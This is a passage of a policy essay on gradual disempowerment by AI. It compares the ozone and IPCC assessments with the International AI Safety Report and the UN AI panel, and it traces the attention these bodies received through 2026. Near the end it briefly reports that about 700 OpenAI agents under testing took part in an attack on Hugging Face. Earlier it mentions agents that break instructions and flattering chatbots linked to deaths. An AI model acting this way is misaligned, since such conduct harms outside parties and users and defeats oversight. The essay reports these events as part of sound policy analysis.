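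A transcript rarely shows what users value or what they do next, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. The most common severe form was a risk of distorted beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Rates were much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Some users repeatedly asked Claude for the exact wording of romantic messages and appeared to send what it wrote. A few later regretted it, making comments such as "it wasn't me".

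The researchers also looked at conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common over the period, especially after May 2025. This could reflect changes in the models, in how far people trusted AI or in who chose to leave ratings, and Sharma and colleagues could not tell which. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so a panel that relied on customer satisfaction would probably miss the problem.

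### From individuals to institutions

The colonoscopy studies and the Claude study concern individuals. Neither can show whether people are losing influence over society, which could happen even if their skills and judgement did not decline.

Sharma and colleagues ask how well people understand and act on the choices they have, so under their definition even a prisoner can be empowered within the limits of the situation. In gradual disempowerment, people have fewer choices to begin with. Sharma and colleagues call that scenario more permanent, structural and pervasive than what they measured. They also point out that losing a skill need not disempower anyone, since few people suffer from being unable to navigate by the stars now that they have GPS.

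They do suggest one way individual effects could spread. Before AI replaces people outright, teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone. If those teams' work is cheaper or better but reflects their members' values less well, more of the economy and culture could drift away from what people want. To test this, researchers would have to follow organisations over time rather than sample single conversations. Bengio and colleagues have noted the lack of methods for measuring how effects on individuals add up.

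One possible method from the workshop on risk modelling is the Bayesian network, which Jackson and colleagues describe. It sets out how the probability of each event depends on earlier ones. A panel could estimate how likely tax revenue is to shift if labour's share falls by ten points, and how likely governments are to cut services if revenue shifts. It could update these estimates as evidence arrived. The early results would deserve little confidence, but experts would have to say how they think one change leads to another, and each year's data could prove them wrong.

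### The records that companies hold

AI companies have the most detailed records of how people use their systems, and they decide what to publish. The United Nations report's figure of nearly one billion weekly ChatGPT users comes from a statement OpenAI issued with a $110 billion funding round. Other companies report hundreds of millions of users, but the Panel found that none publishes a comparable total across platforms. Even an accurate number of users would not measure how much work or judgement they had handed over to AI.

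Anthropic deserves some credit for a study that reflects poorly on its own product, but two of the study's four authors worked at the company, and outsiders can't repeat the analysis without the company's records. The study covered consumer conversations, whereas an employer replacing staff would probably use AI through a business contract. Records of business use would be more useful for studying gradual disempowerment, but companies have stronger reasons to keep them confidential because they contain customers' trade secrets. The payroll data behind the findings on early-career workers also came from a private company.

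*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes the study of AI's effects on society as "greatly under-emphasized in current research". The report came out of a meeting Singapore organised in May 2026 and has more than 100 contributors, including staff of several leading AI companies. According to the report, the effects are hard to describe with much confidence because they are diffuse and systemic. The field relies partly on companies' reports about usage and partly on analysis of incidents.

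Outsiders can sometimes find evidence without a company's help. Casper and Mindermann cite a study of posts on a public ChatGPT forum, where discussion of emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before mainstream journalists reported on it. But people who post on such forums are not typical users. Companies' usage records are not representative either, because they omit the estimated 6.8 billion people who do not use generative AI. Those people can still lose work to it or live under a government that relies on it.

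Casper and Mindermann also see value in understanding gradual disempowerment, which they discuss as a possible route to loss of control. But in their summary for policymakers, the priorities on AI agents in the economy cover reliability and security, not who loses work or influence.

Both assessment bodies have pointed out the lack of data. Bengio and colleagues list tracking employment and wages as a possible government response, and report that systematic data are limited even on AI-enabled scams and fraud. The UN Panel goes further, warning that AI's economic and social effects will remain hard to measure unless countries update their national statistics and AI developers give statisticians more access. It says this should be done in a way that protects privacy and keeps costs down. Its list of what countries could then track includes productivity, jobs, wages, trade, firm performance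 and distribution, but not political influence.

Jackson and colleagues recommend tiered disclosure for risk modelling, and the same idea could work for usage data. AI companies might publish totals by country and occupation in a common format, and give vetted researchers or statistical offices more detail under confidentiality rules. The companies would probably resist, but statistical offices already require businesses to report wages and sales in confidence.

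Those offices could also survey employers directly, so that not all the data would have to come from AI companies. A yearly survey might ask which tasks an organisation has handed to AI, whether staff can overrule it and whether anyone could still do the work if it failed. Denmark has the official records needed to link the answers to pay and hours, and researchers there have already done this with a survey of chatbot use. The survey would need to start soon, because nobody can go back and ask employers how they made decisions in 2026.

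## What ozone and climate assessments did for public and political attention

There is much better evidence that ozone and climate assessments influence officials than that they revive public interest. People who want an AI equivalent of the IPCC often say that these assessments kept a slow problem in front of the world until governments acted. That combines two claims that need separate evidence, one that reports put a problem back in the news and the other that they keep officials working on it after news coverage fades.

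### Ozone before 1985

In June 1974, before anyone had observed a loss of ozone, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy ozone in the stratosphere. Ozone there shields life from most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Manufacturers used CFCs in spray cans, refrigerators and foam because they were stable, nonflammable and nontoxic. Molina and Rowland reasoned that this stability would let CFCs drift up intact to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. A single chlorine atom could then destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

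The American public reacted to the hypothesis that CFCs deplete ozone before any official assessment appeared. Newspapers and television covered it within months, environmental groups campaigned against spray cans, and many shoppers switched to pumps and roll-ons. The US National Academy of Sciences published its first assessment in 1976, and the government banned most CFC sprays in 1978. The assessment probably helped regulators defend the ban, but people were alarmed by the hypothesis itself and by its connection to a product they used at home.

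Interest then faded, much as Downs would have predicted. CFC spray cans, the best-known source of the problem, had left American shops, but the use of CFCs in refrigeration, foam and solvents kept growing. Scientists kept assessing the problem, with new reports from the American academy in 1979, 1982 and 1984 and others from British, European and NASA teams. The academy's estimate of eventual global ozone loss if emissions continued rose from about 7% in 1976 to over 16% in 1979, then fell to 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984. Each revision reflected better knowledge of the chemistry, but a casual reader could easily have concluded that the danger was passing or that the scientists were guessing.

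Repeated reports did not revive public concern in these years, which are the nearest thing to a direct test of whether they do. The reports also failed to settle the argument among governments. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), a history of the issue's science, industry and diplomacy, Parson blames this failure partly on the number of competing national assessments, which let each side cite whichever one suited it.

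### The ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol

Three events in 1985 came so close together that historians still argue about their separate effects. In March, governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but did not limit any chemical. In May, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by roughly 40% since the mid-1970s, which no model had predicted. The World Meteorological Organization, NASA and several partners were also completing the first truly international ozone assessment.

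The Antarctic discovery came from routine monitoring with an instrument that station staff had been reading since the 1950s. NASA then found the same ozone loss in its satellite records and turned the data into coloured maps, which made the "ozone hole" famous. Sheldon Ungar, a Canadian sociologist, later argued that the public could understand a hole in a protective shield without knowing any chemistry, and that climate change had no equally simple image.

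About 150 scientists from 11 countries worked on the international assessment. The news from Antarctica hardly affected their conclusions because they had already done most of the work. They found that the amount of the two main CFCs in the atmosphere had nearly doubled in ten years, and that emissions at the 1980 rate would eventually destroy about 9% of the ozone layer.

Talks on limiting CFCs began in December 1986. Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, later told a US Senate committee that the dangers the treaty addressed rested on "scientific theories rather than on proven facts" (Benedick, 2005). He recalls that even during the talks, few observers expected governments to agree to strong controls. But in September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialised countries to halve their consumption of CFCs by the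 end of the 1990s. Two weeks later, scientists who had flown research aircraft into the ozone hole announced the best evidence yet that chlorine from CFCs was causing it.

Benedick maintains that the delegates set the ozone hole aside because nobody could yet explain it. The political scientist Karen Litfin thinks it influenced them anyway, by making precaution seem reasonable to people who had earlier found it excessive. Litfin's account is easier to believe, because delegates can keep a subject off the agenda and still know that voters at home are frightened.

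### DuPont and the Ozone Trends Panel

NASA and other agencies set up the Ozone Trends Panel in 1986 to examine the ozone loss over Antarctica and a separate claim, based on satellite data, that ozone was disappearing over the rest of the world. More than 100 scientists took part. They found that one of the satellite's instruments had deteriorated and was exaggerating the loss. But measurements from ground stations showed a real decline of 1.7% to 3% over much of the northern hemisphere between 1969 and 1986, and the panel concluded that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic ozone hole.

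DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. Early in March 1988 its chief executive refused three senators' request to stop production, saying the evidence did not justify stopping. The panel released its summary on 15 March, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs altogether.

This is the clearest case in either the ozone or the climate history of an assessment changing a decision, because so little else happened in those nine days. Mack McFarland, a DuPont scientist, had worked on the panel, so the company could hardly dismiss its findings. DuPont had also publicly promised in the 1970s to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed they were harmful.

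However, giving up CFCs cost DuPont less in 1988 than it would have a few years earlier. The Protocol was about to halve the market, and DuPont had resumed its research on substitutes in 1986. A complete phase-out would push customers towards newer, more expensive chemicals that DuPont was well placed to sell. The panel's report probably determined when DuPont gave up CFCs more than whether it would, and it had this effect by persuading one company's managers, not by arousing the public.

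### What Parson attributes to the assessments

Parson's main argument is that a scientific claim can be well supported and widely known without changing what governments or companies do, because opponents can always cite someone else. An authoritative assessment makes this harder because all sides regard it as having settled the question. Parson believes the 1985 assessment settled the question of what effect continued growth in CFC emissions would have. In September 1986, before the talks began, the main American industry group accepted the need for some international limit on that growth.

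Among the other causes, the ozone hole revived public alarm, which a decade of assessments had failed to do, and companies' research on substitutes made a phase-out affordable. No assessment had recommended a cut of 50%. The negotiators chose that figure as a compromise between the United States, which had first asked for cuts of about 95%, and the European Community, which had wanted little more than a freeze.

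In *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons* (2003), the chapter on 1986 to 1988, Parson points out that major changes in scientific understanding came after governments had adopted the Montreal Protocol. They agreed to a limited treaty while the science was uncertain and tightened it as the evidence improved. This sequence is more relevant to AI than the usual story of proof coming first, because the evidence on gradual disempowerment may stay incomplete for a long time.

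### How Article 6 keeps the subject on the agenda

The negotiators expected the science to change, so they wrote regular reviews into the treaty. Article 6, as published in the Ozone Secretariat's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, obliges the parties to assess the control measures "beginning in 1990, and at least every four years thereafter", using scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (1998), from the US agency NOAA, quotes the Article's requirement to convene panels of experts, who report their conclusions to the parties.

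The parties appoint the panels at least a year before each review. The panels report within a year of starting work, and the parties, who meet every year, decide whether to change the controls. They can tighten limits on a chemical that the treaty already covers through a procedure called an adjustment. The University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* quotes the rule that adjustments bind all parties and normally take effect six months after official notice. Parliaments don't have to ratify adjustments, but adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

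Article 6 requires governments to review the controls but not to tighten them, so it is weaker than admirers sometimes suggest. In practice, governments tightened the controls repeatedly. NOAA lists the assessments alongside the steps in the treaty's development, and the table adds what four of those steps changed.

| Assessment | Treaty change that followed | What governments agreed |
|---|---|---|
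| 1989 | London, 1990 | End CFC production in industrialised countries by 2000 instead of halving it |
| 1991 | Copenhagen, 1992 | Bring that deadline forward to 1996 and add new groups of chemicals |
| 1994 | Vienna, 1995 | Set an end date for methyl bromide, a pesticide |
| 1998 | Beijing, 1999 | Add another chemical and limit production of some CFC substitutes |

The timing suggests that the assessments had influence but proves little, because a new one appears every few years and almost any treaty change will follow one fairly soon. The scientists who prepare the reports differ in how they describe that influence. NOAA's *WMO/UNEP Scientific Assessments of Ozone Depletion* credits the reports with having "guided policymakers" as the controls became stricter, while a 2017 conference talk, AAAS's *The Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion and Its Impacts on Environmental Policy*, makes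 the stronger claim that they motivated the changes. "Guided" is easier to defend, because governments also had other motives, including pressure from companies that had already invested in substitutes. Benedick attributes the growth in the number of controlled chemicals from 8 to over 90 to gradually emerging evidence of damage, some of which reached governments through the assessments.

Parson also gives much credit to the panels on technology and economics, whose members included many engineers from companies that used CFCs. The panels told the parties which uses of CFCs industry could already replace. Electronics firms, for example, had cleaned circuit boards with a CFC solvent, but found that they could use a cleaner made from citrus fruit or change their process so that the boards needed no cleaning. Stricter controls created a market for such replacements, and each success gave the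 next panel more to report. Worldwide use of the chemicals fell by nearly 95% within about ten years, faster than even the optimists had predicted. Neither AI assessment body has a permanent panel like this. Such a panel could tell governments how employers in a given industry might use AI without pushing people out of the industry's decisions.

### Ozone in 2026

The assessments continue although most people stopped worrying about ozone long ago. According to the World Meteorological Organization, the 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies stayed in place. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) adds that the same assessment found unexpectedly large emissions of chemicals that factories use as feedstock, or raw material for other products.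 The treaty largely exempts feedstock. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reported in September on new research suggesting that these emissions and spacecraft debris could together delay recovery by up to a decade.

The next edition, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), already has a 55-page executive summary, and the full report is due at the end of the year. The assessment updates the trends in ozone and the controlled chemicals, and covers how spraying particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet might affect ozone.

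In the first week of November 2026, public and official attention to ozone diverged. On 4 November, NOAA (2026) and NASA announced that the year's Antarctic hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reported the announcement the same day, one day after the American midterm elections. The scientists blamed unusual weather for the hole's size and said recovery was still on track.

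That same week, the parties to the Protocol were meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, where one of the main subjects was HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that the treaty has covered since 2016. The Ozone Secretariat reports that the expert panels showed governments a gap between the emissions countries declare and the amount scientists detect in the atmosphere. Governments encouraged one another to share data and asked the scientists for further analysis. Few people outside the field would have heard of this, but it is routine work for a functioning assessment system.

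The news story drew on a yearly measurement, while the assessment that explains such measurements comes out every four years. An annual figure for some part of gradual disempowerment might therefore attract more coverage than a long report, but it could also mislead readers. In September, Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) had described a recent ozone hole, presumably that of 2025, as among the smallest in decades. Someone who saw both headlines would have learned very little about the long-term trend.

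The Arete report also shows that even the most successful of these systems has trouble paying for measurements once attention fades and the danger seems to be over. WMO warned that the world was losing the ability to track the ozone layer's recovery as the monitoring network shrank. In Kigali, governments discussed new stations, particularly in the global South, but could not agree on arrangements for the host countries.

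### News coverage of IPCC reports

The IPCC has published far longer reports on a far better-known subject, and researchers have studied the coverage closely. *Dominant frames in legacy and social media coverage* (O'Neill, Williams and colleagues, 2015) examined how British and American newspapers and broadcasters, as well as Twitter users, presented the three parts of the fifth assessment, published between September 2013 and April 2014. It looked for frames, the storylines from which an audience learns what kind of problem something is.

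News coverage of the first part of the IPCC assessment, on the physical science, often focused on whether the science was settled and on political fights over it. Coverage of the second part, on the effects of climate change, more often presented climate change as a disaster or a security threat. The third part, on what governments could do to reduce emissions, received much less coverage than the other two, which is a problem for anyone who wants assessments to lead to action. It appeared only two weeks after the second part, so editors may have felt they had just covered the IPCC.

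O'Neill's article about the same study, *Media coverage of UN climate science reports*, questions how newsworthy the IPCC is and notes that pictures of floods and other disasters help a story reach television news but make viewers feel less able to do anything. DeSmog, a site that campaigns for climate action, interpreted the study in *Media Coverage of Climate Science Is Stunting Climate Action, Especially in US* (2015) as showing that releasing the assessment in parts had brought diminishing returns and that weak coverage was reducing public demand for climate policy. The study supports the claim about the staggered release better than the claim about public demand, because O'Neill and colleagues analysed media coverage and not how audiences responded.

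The Media and Climate Change Observatory at the University of Colorado has counted newspaper articles on climate change around the world since 2004. Some of the highest monthly totals came in December 2009 and November 2021, when the UN held climate conferences in Copenhagen and Glasgow. September 2019 was another high point, when millions of people joined climate strikes and the UN held a summit in New York. The IPCC also published a special report on the oceans and ice that month, but the strikes and the summit seem much more likely to have caused the high coverage.

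After Copenhagen, coverage dropped within months and stayed low for several years, with only a small rise for the fifth assessment. A summit attracts more coverage because it lasts about two weeks, brings thousands of journalists to one city and ends in a deal or a failure. An IPCC report comes with one press conference, and other news easily displaces it. The 2022 report on the effects of climate change, for example, came out four days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

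Statistical studies suggest the same. Mike Schäfer, Ana Ivanova and Andreas Schmidt compared possible causes of monthly climate change coverage in Australian, German and Indian newspapers from 1996 to 2010. In most of the countries, international summits and campaigns by international pressure groups mattered more than the weather. Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins combined 74 American opinion surveys from 2002 to 2010 and found that new scientific information had only a small effect on public concern about climate change. Politicians' statements and the amount of media coverage had larger effects. Science could still have had an indirect effect by giving politicians and campaigners something to say, but in a study of this kind that would show up as the effect of the politicians and campaigners.

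### The 2018 report on 1.5°C

The strongest case that an assessment affected the public is the special report the IPCC released on 8 October 2018, which governments had requested when they adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015. The IPCC compared warming of 1.5°C with warming of 2°C and found that staying near 1.5°C would require cutting net carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reaching net zero around 2050.

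Journalists and campaigners turned this into "12 years" to act. Maxwell Boykoff and Olivia Pearman traced the phrase through news coverage in 2019. Other researchers warned that such a deadline could cause panic, or despair once it passed, but people remembered the phrase. In September 2019, Greta Thunberg submitted the report to the US Congress as her testimony and asked members to listen to the scientists.

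The report initially received less coverage than its later reputation suggests. Media Matters, an American watchdog, checked the home pages of the 50 largest US newspapers the morning after the report's release and found that more than half did not mention it. Thunberg's school strike had begun in August, and the founders of Extinction Rebellion, a British protest movement, had also organised before October, so the report did not create either movement, though it gave both a number and a date.

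Surveys by Yale and George Mason universities classed 29% of Americans as "alarmed" about global warming in December 2018, up eight percentage points from March. The IPCC report came out between those surveys, as did a major US government climate assessment, and the same months brought two destructive hurricanes and the deadliest wildfire in California's history. Two surveys are not enough to separate the effects of these events. Most plausibly, the report strengthened concern that was already growing, and protesters sustained that concern for a year, which the IPCC could not have done alone.

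The effect on officials is easier to trace. In April 2018 a British minister announced that the government would ask its climate advisers about a net-zero target once the IPCC had reported, and it did so one week after the report came out. The advisers recommended the target in May 2019, and it became law that June. By then Extinction Rebellion had blocked several of London's main roads and bridges, which probably made it easier for politicians to agree, but ministers had requested the advice months before those protests. The government used the report's scheduled release as an occasion to make a decision, and supporters of an AI panel hope governments will use its reports in the same way.

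### Attention among officials and negotiators

Officials still argue over IPCC reports long after the public has forgotten them. At the UN climate talks of June 2026, India complained that others had labelled its references to carbon budgets "misinformation", according to the Third World Network (TWN), a research and advocacy group. A carbon budget is the amount of carbon dioxide the world can still emit before exceeding a given temperature. India replied that the idea was part of the evidence in the IPCC's fifth assessment, which was then about 12 years old.

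Governments also argue over when the next reports should appear. Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is ‘unprecedented’ in IPCC history* (2025) reported that they again failed to agree on a timetable for the seventh assessment at a meeting in Lima, two years into the process. A central question is whether the reports will be ready for 2028, when countries next take stock of their progress under the Paris Agreement. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026) reported that the dispute continued in March 2026. Its length suggests that governments take the reports seriously. But because the IPCC's members have to negotiate their schedule, a government that fears the findings can try to delay them. The ozone system does not have this weakness, because the Montreal Protocol sets the latest date for each review.

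Governments have studied climate change conscientiously for more than 30 years, but their attention has not been enough to bring emissions down. Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than 60% since 1990, when the IPCC published its first assessment. They might have risen further without the IPCC, but there is no way to test this.

### The conditions that helped, and which of them AI has

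Four conditions seem to explain much of the difference between ozone and climate, but two histories are too few to establish whether any one of them is essential. The entries for AI concern gradual disempowerment, not every risk the Report or the UN Panel covers.

| Condition | Ozone | Climate | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A measurable harm | Yes | Yes | In part |
| Identifiable producers | Yes, and few | Yes, but very many | In part |
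| Available substitutes | Yes, within a few years | Increasingly | No |
| A treaty that must respond | Yes | In part | No |

Scientists can measure the ozone overhead with one instrument and compare it with readings from decades ago. For gradual disempowerment, they have only indirect indicators, such as labour's share of income. A discovery like the one at Halley Bay is unlikely without a long record of the harm itself, in which an abrupt change would stand out.

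A small number of chemical companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, so governments could restrict production without tracking every refrigerator. A kilogram of a given CFC also does much the same damage whoever releases it. AI has a few dominant suppliers too, but one company may use a model to help its staff and another may use the same model to replace them, and limits on suppliers would affect both. Millions of employers and public offices make the decisions that matter most for gradual disempowerment, which makes the problem more like climate change than ozone depletion.

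When governments banned CFCs, people could still keep their food cold with substitute refrigerants. Climate policy became easier as solar panels and batteries grew cheaper, although replacing fossil fuels remains a much larger job. With gradual disempowerment, the cheap substitute is the source of the problem, because AI replaces human work. AI tools that make workers more valuable would be the closest equivalent to a safer refrigerant, but nobody has shown that employers would keep choosing them once full automation was cheaper.

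The Paris Agreement requires countries to take stock every five years and submit new targets, but each country chooses its own. The UN Panel's yearly report to the Global Dialogue gives it a firmer timetable than the IPCC has, but the Dialogue has no controls to adjust, so governments can hear the report and do nothing. When the Assembly reviews the Global Digital Compact in 2027, it could ask each government to reply in writing to the Panel's main findings. That would be far weaker than Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol, but officials would at least have to read the report and decide how to respond.

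## What attention the AI assessments have drawn so far

Governments have had three chances to respond to a full AI assessment: a summit in Paris in February 2025, another in New Delhi a year later, and the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. The joint texts they issued in Paris and New Delhi do not mention the International AI Safety Report. In Geneva they discussed the UN Panel's findings directly, but much of what they agreed on concerned the gap between rich and poor countries.

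| Assessment | Meeting that followed | Place of the assessment | Closest point to structural risk | Role of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Report, January 2025 | Paris | Absent from the joint statement | Market concentration and jobs | Attended, did not sign |
| The Report, February 2026 | New Delhi | Absent from the declaration | Retraining workers | Signed |
| UN preliminary report, July 2026 | Geneva | Presented in plenary | Concentration of power | Sent a White House adviser |

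### Paris and New Delhi

Participants in the Bletchley summit had asked for the Report, and its first full edition came out less than two weeks before the Paris summit. In the Paris joint statement, 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission praised the earlier summits at Bletchley and Seoul and reaffirmed their commitment to the UN Panel, which did not yet exist, but did not mention the Report (Office of the Prime Minister of Canada, 2025).

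Two of their priorities overlap with slow structural risk. They wanted to avoid market concentration, though mainly so that innovation could thrive, and they proposed a network of observatories to study how AI affects jobs. The January edition has sections on both subjects, but this is weak evidence that it influenced either priority, since governments were worrying about monopolies and unemployment long before 2025.

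The United States and Britain did not sign the summit's declaration. Britain's refusal is more surprising because it had commissioned the Report and was running its secretariat. Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration* reports that the British government said little about its reasons, and quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic calling the summit a "missed opportunity". The American vice president, JD Vance, was more forthcoming, telling the summit that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety" (Axios, 2025).

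When the second edition appeared on 3 February 2026, Bengio's office picked out six highlights for journalists. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) lists them as progress in capabilities, fast but uneven adoption, deepfakes, biological misuse, cyberattacks and fallible safeguards. The list leaves out labour markets and human autonomy, the only systemic risks that still had their own sections.

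Some journalists reported more of the findings. *AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), from the German technology site Heise, has a headline about inadequate safeguards but also covers falling demand for entry-level creative work and the effect of AI on critical thinking. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) goes further, reporting the finding that earnings may shift from workers to shareholders alongside a warning from Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, that AI could cause "civil unrest" unless governments and companies soften its effect on jobs. This is closer to the politics of gradual disempowerment than the Report's own labour section is, although Dimon was worried about revolt rather than the neglect that concerns Kulveit and colleagues. The Australian government's web page on the edition by Bengio and colleagues gives labour markets as its only example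 of a systemic risk. None of these accounts mentions gradual disempowerment, which the edition covers in four sentences.

Governments took up even less of it. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund as endorsing the New Delhi declaration. The declaration contains the word "voluntary" ten times but never "risk" or "safety". On work, the signatories took note of principles for reskilling and a playbook on workforce development, both of which assume there will be jobs to retrain for. Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026) reports criticism that the text was too generic to protect the public.

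According to TIME, the India summit, like the one in Paris, was as much a trade fair and an advertisement for its host as a place for diplomacy. This is a problem for the Report because its main audience is the people who attend these summits. Governments have kept holding the summits, but ministers who come to attract investment have little reason to dwell on the dangers the Report lists.

### The American withdrawal from the Report

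The United States signed the New Delhi declaration but had already declined to back the Report, and the Report's advisory panel no longer had an American nominee. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. The Commerce Department did not answer when a journalist asked why. The administration may have disliked something in the text, or it may have been leaving international arrangements in general, as it had left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement that January.

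Staying would have committed the United States to very little. Bengio and colleagues state that the advisory panel gave "technical feedback only" and that neither the panel nor the Report endorses any policy. The American complaint that the UN Panel could lead to global regulation therefore applies poorly to the Report.

The Report lost little expertise, since American researchers still wrote for it and American companies still reviewed it. Uma Kalkar, whose group holds international AI safety events, told Axios in September 2025 that Americans kept attending them, though not always from the government. The greater damage is probably to the Report's standing in Washington. If governments trust a finding more when their own experts helped produce it, American officials now have less reason to trust the Report on any subject, including wages.

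### Geneva

The UN Panel's co-chairs made the concentration of power one of their main messages. At the launch on 1 July 2026, Ressa gave reporters three headlines, which an automatic UN transcript records as "pace is not slowing, the power is concentrating, and control is not guaranteed". Guterres told governments "Do not wait", according to the UN's *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026).

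Ten reporters asked questions. Most asked about the dominance of a few countries and companies, the position of poorer countries, or the Panel's lack of recommendations. Nobody asked whether people might lose influence over their own governments. The Reuters reporter came closest to asking about a slow harm, with a question about why the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank seemed so unconcerned about the economic consequences of the AI gap. Bengio answered that economists wait for strong evidence, which has earned them a good reputation but may not suit a technology that changes this fast.

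A reporter from the news agency AFP drew a comparison with climate change, saying that thirty years ago the IPCC had also mostly described and explained the science, and "it didn't work". Many of its experts had since begun telling governments what to do, so the reporter asked whether a panel that could not make recommendations was too limited. Bengio replied that recommendations were the Dialogue's job. He said people who had watched governments argue over the IPCC's summary had advised the Panel to keep evidence and preferences apart, because mixing them distorts the truth. Ressa, speaking personally and not as co-chair, had said earlier that if governments did not act, journalists would have to take the facts to the public.

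The coverage varied by outlet. UN News listed warnings about agents that break instructions, criminals who use AI in cyberattacks, and flattering chatbots linked to several deaths. Four days later, its preview of the Geneva meeting, Kawamori's *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), put the most extreme danger in its headline. *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026), from IPS, a news agency that focuses on developing countries, gave much of its space to who owns the computing power and how far the global South lags behind. It also raised a structural risk, though one that sets some countries against others, by saying that the concentration of computing power could spread to economic power, military power and influence over public opinion.

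The Dialogue gave the Panel a large audience. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) reports more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. The American government took part at working level, sending a White House science adviser who spoke about adoption and economic growth. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, Brookings Institution, 2026) notes that organisers had received over 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to put building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

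The outcome reflected the governments' priorities. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs saw views converging: AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights (especially the protection of children), and the need for cooperation. None of these obviously covers gradual disempowerment, though human rights could be read broadly enough to include it.

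Concentrated power also received less attention when priorities were set. *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), reports that Guterres took three lessons from the Panel, about the speed of AI development, the concentration of power over it and the persuasiveness of AI-generated falsehoods. But the four priorities he then gave the Dialogue were safety, red lines, capacity and transparency (IISD, 2026). Helping poorer countries build capacity would spread power among states, but it would not help citizens whose own state needed them less.

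### Use in legislation

The assessments have had more visible effects on law than on summit texts. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion among policy experts on 23 July 2026, held under rules that keep speakers anonymous. The experts discussed SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, whose provisions on public incident reporting draw on both the Report and a study the state commissioned. They also noted that the Report's three categories of misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks now appear in Chinese AI law and affect how China tracks harms. They thought governments in different forums were converging on the same issues, including labour markets and individual autonomy, partly because both assessment bodies had covered them.

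Lawmakers' borrowing from the AI assessments is a form of influence that headline counts don't measure, and it resembles the influence of the ozone and climate assessments on officials. Its value for slow harms depends on what lawmakers borrow. A category for systemic risks gives Chinese officials a place to record gradual changes, while California's incident-reporting rules help only after an incident has occurred.

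### The break-in and the resignation

About 700 OpenAI agents being tested took part in an attack on Hugging Face that began four days after the Geneva Dialogue closed, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In the same month, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" AI development.

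In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". The post had over 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares this with two earlier resignations over safety. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about a million in two days. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, then backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Within about 48 hours, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

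Nobody seems to have published a comparable count of news stories about the assessments or of people who have heard of them. The figures for Coxon are weaker evidence of attention than they look, since a view on X means only that the post appeared on somebody's screen. But they do show that much the same warning can attract a hundred times more attention in one month than in another.

Lichtenberg offers two explanations. One is that Coxon's audience was already angry. American opinion had turned against data centres in February and March 2026, and by September 64% of people in one poll opposed building them rapidly and 77% were worried about electricity prices. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* describes protests against data centres across the country in July. The other is an availability cascade, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which a claim comes to seem more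 plausible because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true.

An assessment body controls neither mechanism. It cannot choose when the public will be ready to listen, but it can have something in print by then, and its members can speak publicly. Bengio did so in September, publishing an article in *TIME* on the same day as Coxon's posts, according to BetaKit's *Are AI labs "gambling with our lives"?* (2026).

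### Whether the events helped or hurt slow risks

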